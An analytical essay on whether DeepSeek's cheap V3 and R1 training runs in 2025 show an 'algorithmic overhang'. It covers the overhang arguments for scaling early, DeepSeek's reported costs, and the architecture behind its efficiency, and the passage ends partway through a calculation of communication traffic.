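# DeepSeek's 2025 efficiency shock as evidence about algorithmic overhang

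## What is an algorithmic overhang, and why would DeepSeek bear on it?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models and publishes them for anyone to download. On 26 December 2024, DeepSeek (2024) introduced V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) described V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. On 20 January 2025, the company released R1, which it made by training V3's underlying network further to work through a problem before answering. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on par with OpenAI's o1, and the licence let anyone reuse or sell the model. Chip stocks fell sharply a week after R1's release.

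Much of the surprise was about who had done this and how few resources it had taken. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributed the result to shrewd chip buying, in-house expertise and many small improvements in software and training, rather than a single breakthrough. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that costs had been falling like this for years, and that the novelty was that a Chinese company was the first to demonstrate the latest drop.

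If a company with fewer resources could come that close to the American leaders, the leaders may have been missing a good deal of improvement that better methods could already have delivered on their own chips. That possibility bears on OpenAI's case for building powerful AI soon, which rested partly on the claim that this leaves less room for a sudden jump later.

### How better methods stand in for chips

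Training a language model means adjusting its parameters in many small steps until it predicts text well. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For a standard network, training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text.

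Scaling laws describe what the arithmetic buys. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. $E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink slowly as the model and its training text grow, so steady improvement takes ever larger multiples of compute.

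Amodei illustrates this with made-up numbers. A $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a company finds a method with a compute multiplier of 2, meaning that it gets the same result from half the training compute, it can train the 40% model for $5 million. Or it can keep spending $10 million and get the performance that used to cost $20 million, which is about 46% on this curve. A multiplier of 10 would raise the $10 million model to 60%. By Amodei's account, companies regularly find multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes one of around 2, and once in a while one of around 10. They tend to use the gain to train a better model while spending as much as before, or more.

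Effective compute puts chips and methods on one scale. Tom Davidson's takeoff framework for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, defines it as software multiplied by physical compute. If one FLOP with 2025 methods does the work of ten with 2020 methods, then a 2025 training run has ten times the effective compute of an equally large run from 2020. Ho and colleagues build the same idea into the scaling law. They replace $N$ and $D$ with an effective model size and an effective dataset, each of which grows exponentially with the calendar year $Y$ from a reference year $Y_0$:

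$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Growth rates estimated from about 230 language models imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

That figure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens to predict each one from those before it. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it isn't yet good at following instructions. A second stage makes it useful, and for R1 this stage relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a simple program checks the final answers, and training makes the lines of reasoning that ended in correct answers more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewarding R1-Zero, an experimental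 forerunner of R1, for correct answers and for a required layout, with no constraint on the reasoning before the answer.

Until about 2023, companies put nearly all their training compute into the first stage of training. According to Amodei, the second stage was so new in early 2025 that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains. A measure based on text prediction captures none of these gains, so it leaves out half of the DeepSeek episode.

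### Why scaling early was supposed to be safer

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sorted possible futures by whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. AGI there means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, and takeoff is the passage from roughly that level to far more capable systems. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought soon and slow the safest combination. A slow takeoff gives people time to study the systems and adapt to them. If AGI came soon, he argued, coordination would probably be easier, and takeoff would probably be slower because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

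Two outsiders quoted that sentence and tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind it in a forum post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. They had no contact with OpenAI's leadership and did not fully believe the argument, but they wanted to give critics a strong version to respond to.

The argument about chips is roughly that the supply of computing power grows whether or not anyone trains large models with it. If developers hold back for some years, or a moratorium on large training runs makes them, unused chips accumulate. When training resumes, somebody can use those chips to make training runs many times larger in one step, and capability jumps. Safety researchers hope to use each generation of models to help make the next one safe, and a jump skips the generations in between. If developers instead use chips as they arrive, no idle stock builds up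 to make a later jump possible.

The coordination part depends on what the industry was like when the two were writing. There were only a few leading laboratories, all Western and most of them openly worried about AI risk. More laboratories, or more reckless ones, would find it harder to agree to slow down at a critical moment.

The drawback is that AGI comes sooner. The two writers concede that late AGI with a slow takeoff would be even better, but they argue that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. They also argue that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems and governments have something concrete to respond to. On this view, reaching AGI sooner can be worth it if the takeoff is slower.

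A commenter on the post roughly estimated this tradeoff. If better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as better hardware, and a pause halts only the algorithms, then pausing for six months now loses about three months later. Scaling early is then better only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. The two writers would probably say it is. But the estimate also assumes that research on algorithms stops during a pause, and researchers could keep finding better methods with small models while large ones were banned.

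Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* raised a different objection, that Altman's effort to vastly expand the chip supply conflicted with a wish to keep the overhang small. One can reply that chips put to use immediately are not idle, but with more chips in use, any later improvement in methods would still apply to more compute. The two forum writers nearly make this point when they warn that slowing down might create "compute (or other kinds of) overhang", but they discuss only compute.

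### One word for several stocks

Part of the trouble is that people use "overhang" to mean different things. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Zach Stein-Perlman reports that his friends gave different answers when he asked what "hardware overhang" meant, and he recommends avoiding such terms or defining them on every use.

In one long-standing usage, an overhang exists when better algorithms could use existing machines far more efficiently than current ones do. In chess, for example, it took the supercomputer Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994. Ordinary desktop computers were therefore powerful enough to beat Kasparov three years before the match and lacked only the program. Ho and colleagues recount a similar experiment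 with SAT solvers, which test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Solvers from 2019 running on 1999-era computers handled about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 computers.

Stein-Perlman proposes a standard definition in which an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. This definition does not involve better programs. His longer essay for AI Impacts, *Cruxes for overhang*, proposes measuring overhang in orders of magnitude of training compute. The overhang consists of chips, or money that could quickly buy the use of them, that nobody is currently putting into the largest runs. Altman's argument depends on this sense of the term.

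Other writers use the term for the number of copies that can run once training is over. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* applies it to a world in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems exists by the time the software does. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which was trained on a cluster of about 24,000 GPUs, the specialised chips used for AI. Each GPU can generate about 2,000 tokens a second, and the post assumes 40 tokens a second per copy, so the cluster could run about 1.2 million copies at once when training ends. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* gives figures of tens of thousands of GPUs for training and a few dozen for each running instance, which imply far fewer copies, perhaps a thousand. Much of the gap probably comes from counting different things, since a single instance can carry on many conversations at once.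 On either count, scaling early does not remove this kind of overhang, because a bigger training run brings a bigger cluster with it.

Writers have used different names for the situation in which the hardware is ready and the algorithms are not. *Prediction we are in an algorithmic overhang* uses the name in its title, but a reader pointed out that Steven Byrnes, another writer on AI safety, had called the same situation a "hardware overhang." From here on, *hardware overhang* means a stock of available chips large enough that capability could rise quickly once someone used it fully. *Algorithmic overhang* means better methods, not yet in use, that could make capability jump on chips that already exist, which is closer to the chess case.

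### When slack becomes an overhang

The chess example also shows why that last definition needs the word "jump". Chess programs of Deep Blue's era could have played much better on the same machines, but programmers needed years to find the improvements. Algorithmic slack is the improvement available at fixed training compute from better methods or data that are not yet in use, and there is nearly always some. Stein-Perlman makes a related objection to the claim that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. Arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware, so the claim is uninformative unless one specifies which methods are within reach.

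Slack must be large to amount to an overhang. On Amodei's hypothetical curve, an efficiency multiplier of 2 adds six percentage points, which is hardly a discontinuity. Ten separate improvements of 1.2 each multiply to about 6 if they don't overlap, but if they arrive one per quarter, the result is two and a half years of ordinary progress.

Someone also has to find the improvements quickly, and AI systems that do AI research might be able to. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that such systems could become dramatically more capable through better software on existing hardware. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this with the number of chips and human researchers held fixed. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on capability and efficiency both exceed one. The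 return on capability tracks how fast AI takes over the research tasks that only humans can do. The return on efficiency is how many times the research labour from a fixed stock of chips doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Tadepalli calls that labour "effective compute", which is a different quantity from the training measure above.) The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, the latter with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the model's simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress is the largest single source of uncertainty.

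Finally, the methods have to work on the chips people already have. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates algorithmic advances that help at any scale from those that help little or not at all until compute increases. An improvement that helps only in runs ten times larger than anyone can do now will not produce a jump this year.

Scaling early puts idle chips to use but affects algorithmic slack only indirectly. Measured by training compute, the industry did scale early: the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the most compute-intensive models have used about five times more each year. Suppose a company puts everything it can raise into one training run, say $100 million on Amodei's curve, and leaves no chip idle. Its model solves 60% of the tasks. A month later, somebody discovers a method that gets ten times as much out of the same compute. If the curve continues, the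 same chips can now produce a model that solves 80%, the same gain that a tenfold stock of idle chips would have allowed. Using its chips promptly left the company with no hardware overhang, but it did not prevent this jump, because the company's methods were still ten times less efficient than they could have been.

Indirect effects can either reduce slack or add to it. Stein-Perlman argues that a laboratory will do better with a run of $10^{28}$ FLOP if it did one of $10^{27}$ a year earlier, because developers learn from experience. Progress also brings in revenue, talent and AI tools that speed up research. These help developers find better methods sooner and in smaller steps, which keeps slack from accumulating. But Stein-Perlman also notes that some algorithmic improvements become available, or worthwhile, only at larger scale. In that case, larger runs also create new slack.

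Stein-Perlman suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of compute. The weaker that model would have been, the more of GPT-4's capability came from better methods rather than more compute. Nobody trained such a model, but DeepSeek offers roughly the reverse comparison, with similar capability and less compute.

The comparison is limited because V3 and R1 came close to models that already existed. Matching a known capability with less compute is catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the best capability anyone has reached, and a dangerous jump would have to happen at the frontier. Catch-up progress is evidence of an overhang there only if the same methods would also improve the largest training runs, and if the companies doing those runs had not already adopted equally good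 methods. American laboratories publish little about how they train their models, so they could have been using equivalents of DeepSeek's techniques for months while outsiders thought the savings were still available.

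## What did DeepSeek's models cost to train?

The figure of under $6 million comes from a table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek measured training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. It used Nvidia's H800 chips, which do arithmetic as fast as the better-known H100 but exchange data with other chips more slowly.

| Stage of training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
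|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328M |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238M |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010M |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576M |

The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek paid, but the exact price doesn't matter much. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses rents between $1.50 and $3.00 to price comparable runs, which would put V3 between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. The number of GPU-hours matters more, and anyone can roughly check it.

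### Checking the V3 figure

The rule $C \approx 6ND$ gives V3's training compute, with one adjustment. V3 is a mixture of experts, a network split into many parts of which only a few work on each token, so $N$ should count only the 37 billion parameters active at a time and not all 671 billion:

$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

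Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that compute comes to about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second for each chip. In January 2025 Epoch AI put the H800's theoretical peak at about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers, the low-precision format DeepSeek used for much of the work, so the chips ran at about 23% of their peak. If DeepSeek had left out a large part of its GPU-hours, this percentage would probably be implausibly high, but 23% is unremarkable. Epoch AI was more puzzled by why the run had cost so much, and attributed this to the time that chips in a mixture-of-experts network spend passing data to one another.

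*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, which matches the table. The paper's utilisation figure of 39% to 44% is compatible with Epoch AI's 23% because it is measured against the chip's 16-bit peak, which is much lower than the 8-bit peak. All these numbers come from the same company, so they show that its account is consistent but not that it is true.

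Some people doubted the account because V3 seemed too good for so little compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B had used about twice as much and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to V3's better methods. That is probably right, but it would be circular to defend the reported cost this way and then use that cost as evidence of better methods. The arithmetic above is better support. Its one weakness, which Amodei pointed out while accepting the $6 million figure despite running a competitor, is that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens.

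If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many tokens as it reported, training V3 would have taken about 5.5 million GPU-hours. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, took 30.8 million GPU-hours, and V3 clearly beat it. V3 would therefore still have used less than a fifth of Llama's total.

### What R1 added

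The first version of the R1 paper gave no cost figure, so Epoch AI estimated one. It multiplied the number of training steps by the number of questions per step, the answers generated per question, the average length of an answer and the arithmetic per token. It took some of these numbers from DeepSeek's earlier work. Epoch AI estimated $6.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for the main phase of reinforcement learning, and about $1 million for everything R1 added to V3. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, suspected that DeepSeek had omitted the cost because the true figure would reveal more chips than it wanted to admit to having.

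DeepSeek disclosed the figure in September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. The figure was lower than the estimate. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the experimental R1-Zero trained on 512 H800s for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. R1 trained on the same chips for about 80 hours, or 41,000 GPU-hours. Producing example answers for R1 to learn from took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

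Epoch AI overestimated the number of answers R1-Zero generated in training by far more than it overestimated the cost. It assumed 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each, but DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 answers each. Over the whole of training, R1-Zero generated about a hundred times fewer answers than Epoch AI assumed, yet the GPU cost was only about five times lower than its guess of $1 million. The chips must therefore have run far less efficiently than in pretraining. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI supposed, utilisation was only about 1% of the 8-bit peak. Low utilisation is normal in reinforcement learning, which spends most of its time generating text one token at a time, leaving the chips' arithmetic units mostly idle. On the same assumption about answer length, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 4% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining but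 only about 0.2% as much arithmetic.

The sum in headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* covers only the step from V3's base model to R1, which the headlines made easy to miss. It comes on top of the cost of the base model, which Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* rounds up to about $6 million. The two together come to just under $5.9 million. DeepSeek also tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older A100 chips, and left those experiments out of the total.

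### What the figures leave out

The V3 report says that its $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, so DeepSeek never presented it as the cost of developing V3. The charge that DeepSeek understated its costs is therefore mostly a complaint about how other people used the number. Patel and colleagues compared treating the figure as the total cost to taking one line from a product's bill of materials and calling it the whole cost.

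The experiments left out of DeepSeek's figure probably used more compute than the final run. Laboratories usually test an idea on many small models before using it in a large one, and the newsletter Interconnects guesses that V3's pretraining experiments used two to four times the reported compute. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, that would add $11 million to $22 million. Interconnects is written by one of the developers of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, who recalled that the team fine-tuned about 1,000 versions to settle on a recipe, of which a table like DeepSeek's would count only one.

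The table also leaves out failed runs. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier point during V3's pretraining, but the table would not show models that it abandoned before then. The table also excludes staff pay and the training of the R1-series model whose outputs helped teach V3 to reason. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year, according to Interconnects.

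The largest omission is the cost of the chips. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI for trading, and the two share computing resources. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reported that the fund had put 1 billion yuan, roughly $150 million, into a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Patel and colleagues estimated that by January 2025 the two companies had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips. About 10,000 were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. Much of the rest were H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could still sell in China. Patel and colleagues were confident that spending on chips had passed $500 million. They estimated that all the servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate.

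These are an analyst firm's estimates, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. Other figures offer less support than they seem to because they rely at least partly on the same source. Amodei also mentions 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, but he is repeating the same reporting and says he can't be certain it is true. Interconnects gives a range of 20,000 to 50,000 A100 equivalents, and the top of that range also comes from Patel.

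A fleet of 50,000 chips would not contradict the V3 figure. Running that many for a year supplies 438 million GPU-hours, and training V3 took less than 1% of that. DeepSeek's chips were also needed for serving customers, running experiments and High-Flyer's trading, and they were not all in one place. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they designed for V3 could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited it to just over 2,000.

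The most recent figure for DeepSeek's chip holdings comes from a leaked transcript of a 2026 meeting with investors. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke of an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. The transcript's reliability is uncertain, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the remarks only as "widely attributed" to Liang.

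### Final runs as a share of research

DeepSeek has not published how it divides its compute, but Denain and Wu estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final training runs at three other companies. The estimated share was 9.6% at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. It was 22.6% at MiniMax, which spent $141 million over a year, and 12.3% at Z.ai, which spent $216 million. The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, come from the documents they filed to list their shares in Hong Kong.

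These shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume chip rental prices and utilisation, and because a single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute. They are also shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher. Still, all three companies spent most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, despite differing greatly in size.

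If DeepSeek resembled these companies, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 would imply $26 million to $61 million of research compute. That equals 1,500 to 3,500 chips running all year, a small part of the estimated fleet of 50,000. DeepSeek trained other models in the same period, which would raise these figures somewhat. Even so, either most of the fleet was doing something other than research, DeepSeek experimented far more per final run than these companies did, or the fleet estimate is too high.

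### Which comparisons are fair

In early 2025, people often compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies spend. Amodei objected that the first figure is the cost of training one model and the second is the cost of running a company. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3's final run was about four to nine times cheaper.

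Interconnects estimates that a year of DeepSeek's operations costs closer to $500 million. That looks plausible beside its Chinese peers. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $314 million in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and development.

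| What is compared | DeepSeek | American company | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run with final run, in GPU-hours | V3: 2.8 million | Llama 3 405B: 30.8 million | 11 |
| Final run with final run, in dollars | V3: $5.6 million | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: a few tens of millions | about 4 to 9 |
| Company budget with company budget, per year | about $500 million | Anthropic, 2025: $9.7 billion | about 20 |
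| Final run with research budget (not like for like) | V3: $5.6 million | OpenAI's research compute, 2024: $5 billion | about 900 |

The ratio of 900 arises mostly from comparing one run with a year of research. The third row is the least certain of the fair comparisons, since the DeepSeek figure is a guess and Anthropic's spending comes from a later year. Still, it suggests that Amodei understated the gap when he wrote that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from American laboratories'. He was comparing stocks of chips, and a company can own a third as many chips as a rival while spending far less each year.

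The relevant number for algorithmic slack is the compute in the final run, about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, because a company that already knows a method does not have to repeat the experiments that led to it. DeepSeek's methods would save as much compute in the next run even if it had spent $1 billion finding them. FLOP are a better measure than dollars, which change with GPU rental prices, or GPU-hours, which change with how busy the chips are. The measures roughly agree here. V3 needed about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3 405B, by Zhao and colleagues' count, so most of the elevenfold reduction in GPU-hours came from doing less arithmetic.

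The research budget limits who can find such methods in the first place. A group with $6 million could not have developed V3, because it could not have paid for the experiments or the staff and chips to run them. It might be able to use the methods once DeepSeek had published them. Denain and Wu argue that if most of the spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can get the same result for a fraction of the original cost. Interconnects was more cautious, predicting that it would take a few years before a model as good as V3 could be trained for about $5.5 million, and that until then a newcomer would have to hire expensive people to solve many of the same problems again.

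## What made DeepSeek-V3 cheap to train?

A laboratory can make a training run cheaper by doing less arithmetic per token, learning more from each token, or getting each chip to work faster. Speeding up the chips doesn't count as a compute multiplier, because the run still needs the same number of FLOP, but it lets an existing cluster train a bigger model in the same time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* attributes V3's efficiency to latent attention, mixture of experts and low-precision arithmetic, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. Existing experiments suggest that most of the saving in training came from the mixture of experts.

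### Mixture of experts

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 61 in V3. Each layer first applies attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes the token by itself. In a dense model, the whole feed-forward network runs on every token. In 58 of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced that network with 257 smaller ones called experts. One of them, the shared expert, runs on every token. A small component called the router scores the other 256 on how well they suit the token, and only the eight highest-scoring experts run.

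Each expert has about 44 million parameters. By Epoch AI's count, the 256 routed experts in each of 58 layers hold about 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters. Only nine experts per layer run for each token, and they total about 23 billion parameters across the 58 layers. Attention and the other parts that always run bring the active total to 37 billion.

By the $6ND$ rule, a dense model with 671 billion parameters would need $671/37 \approx 18$ times as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3 to train on the same text.

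A dense model with as many total parameters as V3 would also be better than V3, because it would use every parameter for every token. The factor of 18 therefore overstates the gain. A fair comparison would use a dense model that is only as good as V3, and finding out how large that model must be would take experiments.

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, ran such experiments at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, training more than 300 models. They calculated the gain from a mixture of experts by dividing the compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss by the compute the mixture needs. They cite DeepSeekMoE, a forerunner of V3 that uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters at a time. It performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters, a gain of 2.5. They also built a much sparser model, with 17.5 billion parameters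 in total and 0.85 billion active. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using about a seventh of the compute. In both cases the gain was much smaller than the ratio of total to active parameters, which was almost 6 for DeepSeekMoE and about 21 for the sparser model.

V3 is closer to the sparser model. It uses about 3.5% of its experts on each token, compared with 3.1% in that model, and divides them somewhat less finely. A gain of around 7 is therefore a reasonable guess for V3, but Tian and colleagues predicted that gain for a run with about 1/300 of V3's compute. They also found that the gain rises with compute, so 7 may be too low.

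A mixture of experts only works well if the router spreads tokens evenly. Without correction, routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training and so receive still more tokens, while the rest learn little and the chips holding them sit idle. The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for imbalance that training minimises along with the prediction error. This evens out the load but makes the model worse at predicting text than it could be.

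In V3, DeepSeek gave each expert $i$ an adjustable bias $b_i$. The router ranks experts by $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is the ordinary score. The training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones, by a small fixed amount each time. The bias affects only which experts run, and each expert's contribution to the result still depends on $s_i$, so the correction interferes less with what the model learns. DeepSeek calls this method "auxiliary-loss-free", though it kept a weak auxiliary loss that penalizes extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

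The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* includes an ablation of this method, comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without it. At 229 billion parameters, the bias method improved text prediction from 0.656 to 0.652 bits per byte (lower is better). It also raised the share of school mathematics problems solved from 70.7% to 74.5%, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about a point. The method helps, but its benefit is small compared with the gain from using experts at all.

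### Latent attention

Each layer of V3 has 128 attention heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones in different ways. For every earlier token, each head needs a key, which it matches against the current token, and a value, the information it passes on when the match is good. When the model generates text, it stores these keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. With standard attention and 128 numbers in each key and value, it would hold $2 \times 128 \times 128 = 32{,}768$ numbers per token in each layer.

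Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version instead. If $h_t$ is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents token $t$ inside the model, then

$$c_t = W^{DKV} h_t, \qquad k_t = W^{UK} c_t, \qquad v_t = W^{UV} c_t$$

The first matrix compresses $h_t$ into a latent vector $c_t$ of only 512 numbers. The other two expand it into keys $k_t$ and values $v_t$ for all the heads, and training adjusts all three matrices together with the rest of the model. Of these vectors, only $c_t$ needs to be cached. When running the model, operators can merge the two expansion matrices into neighbouring ones and avoid computing the full keys and values. The usual way of encoding a token's position would prevent this merging, so DeepSeek encoded position in a separate key of 64 numbers that all heads share.

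That leaves 576 numbers per token and layer. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) puts this at 1,152 bytes, 57 times less than the 65,536 for standard attention. Few of V3's rivals used standard attention, though. Llama 3 405B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B already shared keys and values among groups of heads. Zhao and colleagues give V3's cache as 70 KB per token across all layers, about a seventh of the Llama model's 516 KB and a fifth of Qwen's 328 KB.

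The smaller cache does almost nothing to make pretraining cheaper, because in pretraining a model processes all the tokens of a passage at once and doesn't keep a growing cache. It saves money when the model runs, because a chip can serve more users or handle longer texts. It also helped with the text generation in R1's reinforcement learning. But the smaller cache requires more arithmetic. Epoch AI calculates that V3's attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for Llama 3 70B.

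Latent attention would lower training costs if it produced a better model from the same compute. DeepSeek tested this for V2, V3's predecessor, and published the ablations in May 2024. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, report that latent attention outperformed standard attention. They find this surprising, because keys and values rebuilt from a compressed vector should contain less information. They suspect that the separate position key was responsible, but DeepSeek never tested that part alone. Epoch AI reads the ablations as showing significant gains over methods that share keys and values among heads, but says it is unclear how far to trust the results. Nobody has converted them into a compute multiplier. The compression probably did not harm quality, and DeepSeek has kept using the idea. Raschka, in *Recent Developments in LLM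 Architectures*, lists compressed attention among the features of DeepSeek V4.

### Predicting two tokens at once

At each position in a text, an ordinary model learns from a single target, the next token. DeepSeek added a module, one layer deep, that uses the main model's internal state to predict the token after that as well. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{after next}}$$

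with $\lambda$ well below one, so the second prediction counts for less. The extra target gives the model more to learn from each passage and favours internal states that contain information about what comes later.

DeepSeek's ablation again used a model of 229 billion parameters. With the extra module, it solved 53.7% of the programming tasks in the HumanEval benchmark, up from 44.5%, and 74.0% of the school mathematics problems, up from 72.3%. Its MMLU score fell by about a point. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the programming gain amounts to 15 more solved. Ordinary next-token prediction hardly changed, from 0.658 to 0.657 bits per byte, so measuring algorithmic progress by loss, as Ho and colleagues do, would give a compute multiplier of about 1.

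Wang and Kantarcioglu object that the ablation ignores the extra training time. Adding one layer to the existing 61 and a second pass through the output stage probably increases it by a few percent. After training, DeepSeek can drop the module or use it to guess ahead during generation. According to Zhao and colleagues, 80% to 90% of the guesses are right, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. As with latent attention, the clearest benefit is in running the model.

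### 8-bit arithmetic

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's large matrix multiplications. These take half the memory, and an H800 GPU can in theory multiply them twice as fast. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 values, so numbers have to be rounded more coarsely, and the errors can spoil a long training run.

To limit rounding errors, the training program divided numbers by a common scaling factor before rounding, so that the largest just fit the 8-bit range. If one number in a group is far larger than the others, this pushes the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek therefore used small groups, so that an outlier affects few other numbers. It scaled the data flowing through the network 128 numbers at a time, and the parameters in blocks of 128 by 128. The H800's 8-bit circuits also keep too few digits when they add up thousands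 of products, so the program moved the running totals at regular intervals to other circuits on the chip, which added them with 32-bit precision. Attention, the routers and a few other sensitive parts stayed at higher precision throughout.

DeepSeek compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and found that the loss differed by less than 0.25%. That is less than half of what the new load balancing gained. The actual speed-up is less clear, because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives only the theoretical doubling. That doubling applies only to the multiplications, and moving the running totals back and forth uses up some of it.

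### Hiding the communication

V3 is too big for one chip, so DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight machines. A token's experts usually sit on other chips. The system therefore has to send the token's 7,168 numbers out to them, and then collect the results, in each of the 58 layers. Epoch AI estimated the traffic for the outward trip alone, during the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions:

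$$2\ \text{bytes} \times 8 \times 7168 \times 58 \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 10^{20}\ \text{bytes}$$

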